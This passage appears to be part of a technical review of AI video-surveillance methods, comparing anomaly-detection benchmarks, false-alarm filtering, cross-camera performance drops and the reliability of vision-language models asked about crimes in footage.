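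GS-MoE, the method of D'Amicantonio and colleagues, reached 91.58% on the usual test. It still led the comparison published in November 2026 in *VIDE*, by Nguetche, Belal and colleagues, whose own method, also called VIDE, needs no training on crime videos. Papers usually report results on XD-Violence, a set of 4,754 videos from films and online platforms, as average precision, which is roughly the mean precision as the threshold falls. The table also includes DeSC, the method of *Decoupled Sensitivity-Consistency Learning for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026), and Holmes-VAD, a vision-language model with extra training for this task.

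| Method | UCF-Crime, ROC-AUC | XD-Violence, average precision |
|---|---|---|
| GS-MoE | 91.58% | 82.89% |
| VIDE | 90.32% | 86.84% |
| Holmes-VAD | 89.51% | 90.67% |
| DeSC | 89.37% | 87.18% |

*Weak Labels Suffice to Read Out Event Response Patterns* (2026) lists another method, LAVIDA, close to the top on XD-Violence with 90.62%. The best method on one collection is the weakest of the four on the other. Results also depend on the measure used. For example, VIDE's average precision on UCF-Crime is only 43.32%.

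It is unclear how much of the rise from 75% to 91% comes from better training methods, because some of it comes from better networks for extracting features. In *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026) trained one simple method on features from two networks. It scored 79.68% with I3D and 85.48% with a large video transformer.

Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, retrained seven methods under identical conditions on several video collections, including UCF-Crime. AR-Net, one of the earliest methods, scored highest with every set of features. It adds to Sultani and colleagues' loss a term that pulls the segments of a normal video towards one another. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a measure similar to average precision, was 0.437. Sultani and colleagues' 2018 method scored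 0.397, higher than the newer UR-DMU (0.363) and MGFN (0.309), both of which report about 87% ROC-AUC on UCF-Crime. Yao and colleagues think part of the reason is that most earlier papers kept whichever stage of training did best on the test videos, while they always used the last stage. GS-MoE builds on UR-DMU but was not among the seven, so it may or may not keep its lead under the same conditions.

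Yao and colleagues did as well with an even cruder method. They copied each crime video's label onto all of its segments, although most segments show nothing unusual, and trained general-purpose detectors that ignore the order of events. The best of these detectors scored 0.453, against 0.441 for AR-Net in the same comparison.

### Waiting for several positive frames

A live system labels video from every camera all day, so brief mistakes add up. Suppose a detector wrongly reports fire in one frame out of 1,000, at random. A 30-second clip at 25 frames a second has 750 frames, so the chance of at least one wrong report is 1 − 0.999^750, or 53%. If the system raises an alarm only after three reports in a row, the chance of a false alarm during the clip is less than one in a million.

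Dumitru and Spînu's fire module uses an object detector to mark possible fire and smoke in each frame. A candidate must then pass a confidence threshold (0.40 for fire, 0.55 for smoke), cover between 0.3% and 85% of the frame, have a plausible colour, and stay in about the same place over several consecutive frames. After an alarm, the module holds back further alarms for the same spot for a while.

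Dumitru and Spînu tested the detector on FIRESENSE, a public set of 49 short videos, 24 with fire or smoke and 25 without. When a single positive frame was enough for an alarm, the detector raised one in 13 of the 25 harmless videos (52%). With all the checks on, it did so in one (4%), while detection fell only from 24 of the 24 videos with fire or smoke to 23. Dumitru and Spînu attribute the improvement mainly to waiting for several frames, though the comparison switched on all the checks at once. On single images, where waiting is impossible, the other checks cut detection from 89.7% to 53.6% and false alarms from 19.4% to 8.9%, so they are unlikely to explain the video result by themselves.

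The 4% is a share of selected videos and doesn't directly measure alarms per day. With one false alarm in 25 videos, the true share could be anywhere from near zero to about 20%. Real mistakes are also not random. An orange lamp that looks like fire in one frame still looks like fire in the next, so it can pass a persistence test that would reject a flicker.

Waiting also delays the alarm. In a trial of the complete system, the alarm came 1.9 seconds after the fire appeared and 3.2 seconds after the weapon appeared.

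Cazáres Leyva, Gachuz Davila and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human Activity Recognition for Subtle Robbery Detection in Surveillance Videos*, apply a similar filter to snatch-and-run robbery, in which a thief grabs something and runs without a fight. Their software estimates 17 joints per person, follows each person, and smooths the joints' paths. It considers each person in a pair as the possible thief and gives the higher probability to whoever moves more. It then calculates measurements that a person can understand, such as the distance from one person's wrist to the other's hip. This distance is measured in torso heights so that people near and far from the camera are comparable.

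A random forest, in which 500 decision trees vote, uses the ten most informative quantities to classify each moment as robbery or not. Nearly all ten are distances between the two people or between a hand and a body, and hand speed is not among them. An operator can inspect these numbers after an alarm, unlike the weights of a video network. But two friends who embrace and part may produce similar distances.

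The alarm switches on when at least N_on of the last W frames are positive, and off when no more than N_off are. W covers about 0.4 seconds, or ten frames at 25 frames a second. Suppose, for illustration, that the limits are six and two. A burst of three wrong frames then has no effect, while six positive frames start an alarm that lasts until only two of the last ten are positive. The gap between the limits stops the alarm from flickering when the count hovers around six. Cazáres Leyva and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms the filter removes.

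The researchers trained and validated the system on 90 clips they had staged. In validation, it found five of six robberies, a recall of 0.83. On 47 clips from the internet, recall fell to 0.59. The published rates imply that it found 10 of 17 robberies there and flagged 5 of 30 harmless clips. The paper also gives 73.3% as the accuracy on harmless clips, which does not fit the recall of 0.83 it reports for them. The software runs on a Jetson Nano, a computer small enough to sit beside a camera, but it misses too many robberies to be more than a prototype.

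### Why accuracy falls on surveillance footage

The drop from 0.83 to 0.59 is one measure of the gap between staged and real robberies, although six and 17 events are too few to measure it precisely. Volunteers in staged clips know where the camera is and repeat much the same movement. Clips from the web have a different bias, since people tend to upload clear, dramatic events, and UCF-Crime excludes unclear clips by design.

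Dumitru and Spînu's action network also did worse on a collection it hadn't trained on. It correctly labelled 94.33% of its validation clips, but 86.7% of 150 clips from UCF-Crime. It wrongly flagged none of the 50 normal UCF-Crime clips, but missed 9 of the 50 fights and 11 of the 50 acts of vandalism. In its own dataset, the normal and fight clips came from RWF-2000 and the vandalism clips from YouTube, so the network may have partly learned to tell the two sources apart. This could help explain why vandalism was its best class in validation. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (2026) notes that many violence studies stress accuracy on the collection they trained on rather than on footage from unfamiliar cameras.

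Most of the errors on UCF-Crime were missed actions that were brief or far from the camera. Distance causes errors partly because detail can be lost before the video reaches the network. If software shrinks a frame from 1,080 pixels high to 224, a person who was 100 pixels tall becomes 21 pixels tall, and a fist about one. None of these studies varied distance alone, so they don't measure its separate effect. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) found in computer-generated scenes that changing the camera angle changed accuracy considerably, and that the same change could improve recognition of one action and worsen it for another.

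Pillars and crowds interrupt people's tracks. In *Auditing Observation-Quality Shortcuts in the Evaluation of Person-Centered Motion*, Kim and Lim (2026) took the UCF-Crime videos of abuse, assault, fighting and shooting, plus normal ones, and calculated 11 measures of how well software had found and followed the people, such as the number of gaps in their tracks. These measures, which don't describe movement, separated violent from normal videos with a ROC-AUC of 0.827 to 0.862, compared with 0.821 to 0.844 for movement features. A system that seems to recognise violence may therefore be partly responding to poor tracking, which rush-hour crowding can also cause on a real platform. After Kim and Lim matched violent and normal videos on the 11 measures, movement features outperformed those measures by 0.046 to 0.141.

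A low frame rate can miss a brief action entirely. A punch that lasts 0.3 seconds covers seven or eight frames at 25 frames a second and one or two at five. At one frame a second, there is a 70% chance that no frame shows it. The clearest measurements of how frame rate affects accuracy come from vision-language models, not surveillance networks. In *Moment-Video* (2026), a test about very brief events, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9% of questions correctly at one frame a second and 38.3% at five. It did no better at higher rates, with 36.6% at 16. For fast kendo strikes, *Effect of Temporal Resolution on Zero-Shot Semantic Understanding of Rapid Human Actions* (2026) reports the best accuracy, 83.3%, at 120 frames a second, though accuracy did not rise steadily with the rate.

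A network can learn to recognise actions by their backgrounds, and then mislabel them when they happen somewhere else. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, tested this with videos of a person doing one action pasted into the scene of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. A three-dimensional convolution network labelled the person's action correctly in 11.71% of the videos and chose the action that matched the background in 26.24%. Training a smaller version on people cut out of their backgrounds reduced the background errors from 23.42% to 2.09%. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary videos from 49.93% to 23.46%, because much of that accuracy had come from the scenery.

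Abdulaziz and Bondarev compared the scores that different detectors gave to normal surveillance footage only. Every detector they examined scored videos differently according to properties of the recording, such as resolution and colour encoding. These properties never change on a fixed camera. Abdulaziz and Bondarev warn that a camera whose footage resembles the crime videos could therefore get high scores all day, while a real event on a camera whose footage doesn't could go unnoticed.

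## Training a detector on normal footage to flag the unusual

The networks described so far learn from examples of the behaviour they have to find. Hardly any examples exist of the most serious events, and a buyer will usually have none from their own camera. Ordinary footage is plentiful, since one camera running at 25 frames a second records over two million frames a day. Anomaly detection software learns from footage in which nothing unusual happens, then scores each new frame by how much it differs from that footage.

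### Measuring the distance from normal

One way to measure the distance is reconstruction. A network called an autoencoder compresses each frame into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from that list. Training on normal frames makes it better at rebuilding them. It should rebuild a van on a footpath badly because it was not trained on such frames, and the average error per pixel becomes the frame's score. Safaei and Kazemi (2026), in *MS2CAST*, point out that a large network may rebuild the van well anyway, so the detector misses it. Some designers therefore make the network rebuild each frame from a stored set of normal patterns. That can also raise the error on normal frames, and the stored patterns suit only the scene they came from.

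Prediction uses the same idea across time. Safaei and Kazemi's own system predicts a fifth frame from four consecutive ones and uses the difference between the predicted and real frames as the score. On a path where people normally walk, a cyclist should appear some distance from where the network predicts. But a person lying motionless after a fall is about as easy to predict as the pavement, so the score may drop again while the person still needs help.

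Both methods compare pixels, so they tend to flag normal behaviour that merely looks different, for example because someone is wearing a carnival costume, as Cao, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Score Matching Paradigm for Video Anomaly Detection and Anticipation*. They instead estimate how probable a frame is among normal ones. This approach can miss abnormal frames that are close to normal ones, a problem they try to reduce by adding information about the scene and the movement in it.

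The third measure, nearest-neighbour distance, needs no training on the camera's footage at all. A ready-made network turns every normal frame into a list of numbers, and the software stores the lists. It does the same with a new frame x and finds the k stored frames most similar to it, n₁ to nₖ:

```
score(x) = 1 − [cos(x, n₁) + … + cos(x, nₖ)] / k
```

Here cos is the cosine similarity. For lists scaled to length 1, it is the sum of the products of matching entries, and it equals 1 when the lists are identical.

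Suppose each list has only two numbers, k is 2, and the stored frames are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). A new frame (0.96, 0.28) has similarities of 0.96, 0.94 and 0.80 to them. The two highest similarities average 0.95, so the score is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. Another new frame, (0, 1), has similarities of 0, 0.6 and 0.8. The two highest average 0.7, so its score is 0.30. With a threshold of 0.1, only the second new frame raises an alarm.

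### An audit across four datasets

Researchers normally test these detectors on footage from the same cameras that supplied the normal examples. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, measured how they perform on a different dataset, using the formula above with k = 5. The audit covers four public datasets. Ped1 and Ped2 show pedestrian walkways, Avenue shows a campus path, and ShanghaiTech covers 13 camera views of another campus. Each has training footage of only normal behaviour and test footage with every frame labelled.

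Rashidi used four pretrained networks (CLIP, DINOv2, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0) to turn frames into numbers, and left their weights unchanged. Testing every combination of four training sets, four test sets and four networks gave 64 evaluations. The training and test footage came from the same dataset in 16 of them and from different datasets in the other 48.

The mean ROC-AUC was 0.704 on the same dataset and 0.499 on a different one, no better than guessing. Averaging Rashidi's results over the four networks gives this table:

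| Normal footage from | Tested on Ped1 | Tested on Ped2 | Tested on Avenue | Tested on ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ped1 | **0.658** | 0.606 | 0.476 | 0.407 |
| Ped2 | 0.461 | **0.845** | 0.449 | 0.384 |
| Avenue | 0.507 | 0.532 | **0.617** | 0.480 |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.560 | 0.589 | 0.539 | **0.695** |

A value below 0.5 means that the new scene's normal frames tended to score higher than its abnormal ones. This is probably because the different paving and light already put every frame far from the stored ones, and a bicycle changes that distance very little.

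The average is close to chance, but individual results range from 0.340 to 0.714. Detectors trained on normal footage from ShanghaiTech averaged above 0.5 on each of the other three datasets, so varied footage may help a little. Rashidi also concludes that the strongest network transfers worst, because DINOv2 had the highest mean when trained and tested on the same dataset (0.725) and the lowest when tested on a different one (0.490). The other three networks scored between 0.495 and 0.511 on different datasets, a spread too small to support a general rule.

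The ShanghaiTech figures need some caution. Rashidi used a redistributed copy of the dataset and says that its absolute scores may differ from the standard ones. Rashidi tested 71,030 frames, of which 5.9% were abnormal. Rashvand, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Frames to Events*, count 40,791 test frames in their cleaned copy, 41% of them abnormal.

The repeat with a second scoring method removes this worry, because it left out ShanghaiTech. The second method fits one bell-shaped distribution to all the normal frames and measures how far a new frame lies from the centre, relative to the spread in that direction (the Mahalanobis distance). On the remaining three datasets, its ROC-AUC fell from 0.704 to 0.497, compared with 0.707 to 0.505 for the nearest-neighbour method, which looks for similar stored frames. The choice of distance therefore made little difference. But both methods used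 the same ready-made networks, so the repeat doesn't test how a detector with its own training would do.

### What 31,931 false alarms an hour means

Rashidi reports a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour at a threshold that catches 90% of the abnormal frames. The calculation assumes ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, so the detector was flagging about 89% of the normal frames. The figure counts individual frames, not the alarms an operator would receive.

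The figure also combines results on the same dataset with results on a different one. On the same dataset, the median was 26,406 frames, or 73%. On a different dataset it was 32,456, or 90%, which is no better than chance, since a detector that flags frames at random must flag 90% of them to catch 90% of the abnormal ones.

If the software sent one alarm for each unbroken run of flagged frames, it could send anywhere from one to 4,070 alarms an hour at the headline rate, because the 4,069 unflagged frames can split the others into at most 4,070 runs. A minimum gap of 30 seconds between alarms, such as RATP used, would cap the number at 120 an hour. These totals are far below the 31,931 flagged frames, but the detector would still flag 53 minutes of a quiet hour, so the operator would learn almost nothing from its alarms.

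Aiming for one alarm per event, which is all an operator needs, would be more realistic and would help more than grouping. In the four datasets that Rashvand and colleagues examined, the average event lasts between 133 and 476 frames, so a detector that flags only a third of those frames can still alert someone in time. The threshold could then be set higher to reduce false alarms, but Rashidi did not measure by how much.

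Working systems group frames before sending an alarm. *From Lab to Field* (Yao, Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial on 16 cameras at a community college, in which the software sent an alarm only if the score stayed above the threshold for three batches of 30 frames in a row. The average time from detection to message was 27 seconds, but the trial did not measure the share of alarms that were wrong.

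Rashvand and colleagues used test footage to measure the share of detections that were correct. They merged the flagged frames of three published detectors into events and counted a detection as correct if the time it shared with a real event was at least a fifth of the total time the two covered. On ShanghaiTech, 58% to 65% of detections were correct. On NWPU Campus, a dataset with 43 scenes, just under 10% were, and smoothing the scores raised this only to 10% or 11%. Abnormal frames make up 17% of the NWPU Campus test footage, far more than an ordinary camera records, so the share would be even lower in use.

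### Published detectors on unfamiliar cameras

Rashidi's detector is deliberately simple. It processes one whole frame at a time, so it has no information about movement, and a small bicycle in the distance barely changes the numbers it computes. When tested on the dataset it was trained on, it also scores well below published systems, although Rashidi calls its scores consistent with the literature. On Avenue it averages 0.617, while the best systems compared in *AnyAnomaly* (Ahn, Jo and colleagues, 2025) reach 0.913. On ShanghaiTech it averages 0.695, against 0.845 for the system in *Beyond Isolated Entities* (2026). A buyer could reasonably ask whether better detectors also fail on a new scene.

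Most of the detectors that researchers have tested do worse on footage from places they weren't trained on. Ahn and colleagues list two detectors that score 0.871 and 0.922 on Avenue after training on it, but 0.543 and 0.629 after training on another dataset. Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Video Anomaly Detection in the Wild*, tested detectors that use only people's joint positions, which should remove the problem of the background. The best of them fell from 0.851 on ShanghaiTech to between 0.498 and 0.633 on four cameras in a car park. Including examples of abnormal behaviour in training doesn't prevent the drop either. In *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026), the best method scores 0.561 when trained on ShanghaiTech and tested on UCF-Crime, and 0.559 the other way round.

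A second objection is to the experiment itself. Installers calibrate each camera, and a fixed camera produces normal footage of its own from the first day, so surveillance need not be the cross-dataset setting that Rashidi says it is "by definition". Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* that detectors should learn from that footage, because what counts as normal depends on the place. Cars may park along one part of a street and not another, and a fight is normal inside a boxing ring but not in the audience.

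Street Scene is a dataset from one camera over a street, where the abnormal events include jaywalking and illegal parking. Three general-purpose methods that score 0.80 to 0.85 on UCF-Crime score only 0.49 to 0.56 on it. Two methods trained on the street's own footage both score 0.67, which means they still rank an event frame below a normal one in about a third of comparisons.

Few researchers model what is normal at each location in a scene. Mumcu and colleagues reviewed 46 anomaly detection papers from major conferences in 2024 and 2025, and none of the papers did this.

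For a buyer who can train on the camera's own footage, the relevant figure from Rashidi's audit is 0.704 rather than 0.499, and a better detector should score higher. Some buyers can't train on that footage. In the French trial, for example, the law forbade it.

### Adapting a detector to a new camera

In *Few-Shot Scene-Adaptive Anomaly Detection*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2020) proposed a compromise in which a detector trains on many scenes and then adjusts to a new one using only a few of its frames. Other researchers skip the adjustment and use extra data instead. The review *Deep Learning for Video Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes one such method, which pastes foreign objects into normal frames to create artificial abnormal ones.

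The comparison by Ahn and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much this recovers on Avenue. Each row covers two detectors.

| Preparation for Avenue | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Training on Avenue | 0.871 and 0.922 |
| Training on another dataset only | 0.543 and 0.629 |
| Adjustment with a few Avenue frames | 0.766 and 0.789 |
| Extra data from other sources | 0.822 and 0.862 |

If we average each pair, a few frames close about 60% of the gap and extra data closes about 80%. These shares are rough because the rows contain different detectors. Ahn and colleagues' own system, a vision-language model, reaches 0.873 without any training on Avenue, but it receives a list of the abnormal events to look for.

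Avenue is a small dataset from a single camera, and results on other datasets are less encouraging. The detector in *VQ-VAD* (2026) learns ordinary human movement from one dataset and runs on others without adjustment. It scores 0.751 on ShanghaiTech, about as well as several detectors trained on that dataset. It scores 0.615 on NWPU Campus and 0.574 on HuVAD, a dataset from seven fixed cameras.

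Another approach is to keep training the detector on each camera's live footage. On the car-park cameras, Yao and colleagues' detectors reached between 89% and 99% of the ROC-AUC that ordinary training achieved on the same camera. These percentages make the detectors look better than they are, because random guessing already gives an ROC-AUC of 0.5. If ordinary training reached 0.60, guessing would score 83% of that.

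Danesh Pazho, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test, reported in *Towards Adaptive Human-centric Video Anomaly Detection*. They trained two detectors on ShanghaiTech and updated them in nine steps on footage from each HuVAD camera. The updated detector beat the original in 98% of comparisons. But the best scores after updating ranged from 0.41 to 0.73, and stayed below 0.5 in three of the 14 combinations of detector and camera. So even after updating, an operator couldn't rely on the detectors for these cameras.

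Nguetche and colleagues estimate what is normal from the test video itself, giving more weight to the clips that initially look least suspicious. This method presumably requires most of the video to be normal. It also needs testing on months of footage from a single camera, since their scores come from collections of separate videos.

### Rare is not the same as dangerous

All of these scores depend on what the makers of each dataset decided to call abnormal. In Ped1 and Ped2, the abnormal events are mainly bicycles and other vehicles on a walkway. Avenue's include running, dancing, throwing paper and coming too close to the camera, and *Forward Consistency Learning with Gated Context Aggregation for Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) also lists "hanging around". ShanghaiTech has some fights and chases, but also skateboards, hand trucks and people jumping. A ROC-AUC of 0.9 on Ped2 therefore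 mostly means that a detector is good at flagging vehicles where people usually walk, though few operators would send a patrol for a bicycle.

The detector's score measures how far footage is from normal, which does not indicate whether it shows anything harmful. A person running across a quiet square may be escaping an attacker or trying to catch a bus, and both get the same score if the frames look the same. Rashidi makes the same point, which holds however well the detector transfers to new cameras. Datasets also differ on what is unusual. Ahn and colleagues note that coming close to the camera is abnormal in Avenue but normal in ShanghaiTech.

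The opposite error, missing dangerous behaviour because it is common, is more worrying. If the normal footage shows people taking a short cut across the tracks every morning, the detector will learn to treat crossing the tracks as normal. Continual training adds to the risk because the detector can gradually come to treat dangerous habits that develop after installation as normal too. A fixed rule that flags anyone inside a polygon around the track bed doesn't have this weakness.

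HuVAD's abnormal events are closer to what an operator cares about, because Danesh Pazho and colleagues limited them to behaviour relevant to public safety, such as punching, strangling and falling. Rashvand and colleagues tested three detectors, which scored 0.52 to 0.65 on HuVAD and 0.81 to 0.87 on ShanghaiTech. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so the choice of behaviours may explain only part of the drop.

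One HuVAD camera films an area where police officers train. Punches there count as normal during a training session and as abnormal at any other time. Four detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.59 on this camera, which is also the most crowded of the seven. The detectors receive only joint positions, and a rehearsed punch can look much like a real one.

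## Asking a vision-language model what a camera shows

An operator can ask a vision-language model a written question about the footage, such as "Is anyone on the tracks?" An anomaly detector flags whatever differs from ordinary footage, and the operator can't specify which differences matter.

### From a typed question to an alarm

The software around the model takes frames from the video, often only one a second because each call to the model is slow. It sends each frame, or a short run of frames, to the model with the question and an instruction to answer yes or no. If the answer is "yes", the software raises an alarm.

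The written answer leaves out useful information. A language model builds its text piece by piece and computes a probability for every possible next piece. If "yes" has a probability of 0.95 for one frame and 0.55 for another, the model will normally output "yes" for both. Software that keeps only the word cannot rank the two frames, and an operator who gets too many alarms has no threshold to raise. *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* (2026) compares scores built from the written answers with scores built from the probabilities, using image and video collections. The written-answer scores always had a lower ROC-AUC, but using the probabilities only to break ties recovered at least 95% of the average gap. Buyers therefore have reason to ask whether a product provides a score or just an answer.

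The main appeal of vision-language models is that they don't need training for each behaviour. *Real-Time Video Anomaly Detection Using YOLO Pose Estimation and CLIP-Based Semantic Scoring* (2026) describes a system that ran on five live cameras by the lifts of a university building in Bangkok. The system uses a simpler relative of these models, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase. Moving it to a new site requires new phrases but no retraining. However, it had four phrases and would need extra software for behaviour that fits none of them.

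An operator can also type something vague. The *MoG-VLM* (2026) system, for example, instructs a language model to look for violence, accidents and "suspicious behaviors", among other things. Someone writing a fixed rule has to decide what counts as loitering, but a vision-language model will produce an answer even if nobody has decided what "suspicious" covers. Auditors could check the American airport officers' list of 94 signs against the research, but a prompt that just says "suspicious" gives them no such list to check.

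### Four small models on crime footage

*VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the 950 crime videos in UCF-Crime, a collection of web surveillance footage used in much of this research. Each model has about 7 billion weights and can run on one high-end graphics card. The researchers took one frame a second and asked about the crime named in the video's label, using three wordings. For a fight, the direct wording was "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" A looser wording asked whether the frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" fighting. The most roundabout asked whether a human observer could reasonably conclude that the frame showed fighting-like behaviour or its consequences. Any answer other than yes or no counted as unclear and raised no alarm.

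Because UCF-Crime labels most of its videos only as a whole, the researchers reviewed 5,909 frames from 65 of the videos themselves and judged the crime recognisable in 2,342. They also ran the models on 50 normal videos, asking about all 13 crimes for each one. The table averages the results for the three wordings. The column for correct flags follows from the two rates before it and the frame counts.

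| Model | Recall (true positive rate) | False positive rate | Flagged frames that were correct | Frames flagged in normal videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25.35% | 6.44% | 72% | 0.07% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.73% | 17.81% | 60% | 1.43% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78.32% | 54.97% | 48% | 17.11% |
| InstructBLIP | 94.71% | 81.95% | 43% | 41.91% |

InstructBLIP had a recall of 94.71%, but it also answered yes for 82% of the frames in which no crime was recognisable. Its recall is high because it tends to answer yes whether or not a frame shows a crime. A program that flagged every frame would have a recall of 100%, and 40% of its flags would be correct, because 40% of these frames show a crime. InstructBLIP was hardly better, with 43% of its flags correct.

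The gap between recall and the false positive rate measures how well a model separates frames with an event from frames without one. It is 13 percentage points for InstructBLIP, 19 for Qwen, and 23 for both LLaVA and DeepSeek. For a yes-or-no detector, ROC-AUC is (1 + gap) / 2, which gives 0.56 to 0.62 for these models. Cavasin and colleagues rank Qwen first, using a combined score that penalises frequent yes answers. Qwen is third on the gap alone, but ranking it first still makes sense for surveillance, where nearly every frame is event-free and a low false positive rate matters most.

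At one frame a second, an hour of normal footage contains 3,600 frames. At the rates in the last column, a single question would lead Qwen to flag about 3 of them, LLaVA 51, DeepSeek 616 and InstructBLIP 1,509. An operator who asked Qwen about all 13 crimes would get roughly 30 yes answers an hour for each camera, before merging neighbouring frames.

All four models flagged far fewer frames in normal videos than in the event-free parts of crime videos. One likely reason is that a frame just before a robbery may already show the robber at the counter. Most of the 13 questions also had little to do with the scene in a given normal video.

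Qwen has a low false positive rate but misses many incidents. It flagged at least one frame in 87% of the fight videos and 87% of the robbery videos, but in only 33% of the abuse videos and 23% of the shooting videos. These figures may overstate how often it detected the incident, since flagging the wrong moment of a video also counts.

Cavasin and colleagues report that Qwen cut review time by more than 85%. This figure compares the computer's processing time with the length of the video and leaves out the time an operator spends checking flagged frames. Qwen took about 0.145 seconds per frame and question, so at one frame per second, one graphics card could run one question on about six cameras. With 13 questions, it would need 1.9 seconds for each second of video and could not keep up with a single camera. The Bucharest action network could in principle serve far more cameras from a laptop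 graphics card.

### How the wording changes the result

With the looser wording, LLaVA answered "uncertain" for 4,720 of the 5,909 frames. Its recall was 16.99% and its false positive rate 13.65%, so its flags were close to random. Together with the averages in the table, these figures imply a recall of about 53% and a false positive rate of about 20% for the other two wordings. The looser wording, which most operators would consider harmless, therefore reduced the model's detections by about two thirds.

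Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a low-cost Google model, clips of one to three seconds from two surveillance collections, ShanghaiTech and CHAD. They wrote or generated 13 prompts and tried each with and without a list of the behaviours to look for.

Without the list, the model answered "normal" for nearly everything. With one prompt, it found 4.69% of the abnormal one-second clips in ShanghaiTech. When the researchers added the list, recall rose to 39.60% and precision fell from 90% to 77%. The best combination reached 53% recall and 81% precision on ShanghaiTech, and the best on CHAD reached 34% recall and 90% precision. Longer and more detailed prompts did not consistently help. Precision would be lower on an ordinary platform, where events are much rarer.

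The model therefore needed a list of behaviours, which anomaly detection was meant to make unnecessary. Rewording a question can change recall as much as moving a threshold, so a buyer should test the exact wording operators will use and repeat the test whenever it changes.

Further training can make a model less sensitive to how a prompt is worded. Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision*, adapted small models using 1,610 UCF-Crime videos and found that their results then varied less from prompt to prompt. But adapting a model requires training examples, which it otherwise wouldn't need. The models received at most 32 frames from any video longer than a minute, so they could miss brief actions.

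### Turning descriptions into anomaly scores

Some systems ask the model for a description instead of a yes or no. In LAVAD, which Zanella and colleagues published in 2024, a vision-language model writes a caption for each frame. A language model then combines the captions over time and produces an anomaly score. The language model receives only text, so if a caption is "two men at a counter" and leaves out a knife, it cannot recover that detail from the image.

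LAVAD needs no training on surveillance footage. *Towards Training-free Multimodal Hate Localisation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it clearly outperformed older detectors trained on unlabelled videos or only on normal ones. Captioning so many frames takes a lot of computing, which *Sparse Reasoning is Enough* (2025) describes as an obstacle to real use. Cavasin and colleagues cite a later method, CPVAD, that first divides each video into coherent stretches. On XD-Violence, this reduced the number of calls to the model from 146,449 to 5,340.

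VERA (2025), by Ye, Liu and He, addresses the wording problem by using coarsely labelled videos to improve the questions, while leaving the vision-language model's weights unchanged. The model then uses the improved questions to give each segment of a video a score and a written reason for it. The method still learns from examples, but an operator can read what it has learned. *MuST-VAD* (2026) groups LAVAD and VERA as systems that need no retraining of the model itself.

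A written reason could help an operator check an alarm, provided it describes something that happened. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) checked systems' reports against 27 recordings from British police officers' body cameras, 118 minutes in all. Between 13.6% and 29.5% of the reported events had no support in the recording, depending on the system. The figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the larger models, was 14.2%. An automated judge decided whether each event was supported, and it agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 sampled events. Body cameras move and record sound, and the recordings over-represent serious incidents, so the error rate for a fixed street camera could be quite different.

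### Larger models on ordinary surveillance footage

The four models in VESSI are small and fairly old, so better ones might avoid their mistakes. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including some of the strongest available in May 2026. The task was to warn of an accident before it happened, so the results don't show how well the models recognise crimes. But the test included 59 normal surveillance videos from UCF-Crime, and the researchers had removed any clip with even a marginal hazard. The prompt told the models to warn only of a concrete, visible danger and to ignore scenes that were merely abnormal.

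The table shows five of the models. The last column covers 201 accident videos from daily life, mostly from home cameras and the web. It gives the share of these videos in which the model first gave a warning after the danger became visible and at least a second before the accident.

| Model | Normal surveillance videos with a warning | Accidents with a well-timed first warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 45.3% |
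| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 24.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 17.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same problem as InstructBLIP, averaging 88 warnings per normal video. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models mostly differ in how readily they warn, since those that caught more accidents also tended to raise more false warnings. Opus 4.7 is a partial exception, because it caught more accidents than Sonnet 4.6 and raised false warnings in about half as many normal videos.

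The normal surveillance videos last 83 seconds on average and total about 82 minutes. Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest rate, raised a warning in five of them. Even if the software merged each video's warnings into one alarm, that would be nearly four false alarms an hour per camera, or about 370 an hour for an operator with 100 cameras. Five videos are too few for a precise estimate, but the true rate would have to be many times lower for an operator to keep up.

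Speed and cost were further obstacles. The fastest model, GPT-5.4 mini, typically took 3.5 seconds to respond, but the test required a decision every 0.3 seconds. Zhao and colleagues estimated that even one query every three seconds would cost more than $2,000 a day per camera for the top commercial models, and up to $12,000 for Opus 4.7. Open models cost $49 to $109 a day but were much too slow.

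### Asking whether to call the police

An operator can also ask a model what to do about a scene. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested this on 928 videos from the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas that owners of Amazon Ring cameras had posted online. Each video showed one person near a home, and human annotators found a theft or an actual or attempted break-in in 39% of them. The researchers showed GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, all long since superseded, up to ten frames from each video. They asked each model "Is there a crime happening?" and, separately, "Should the police be called?", three times each.

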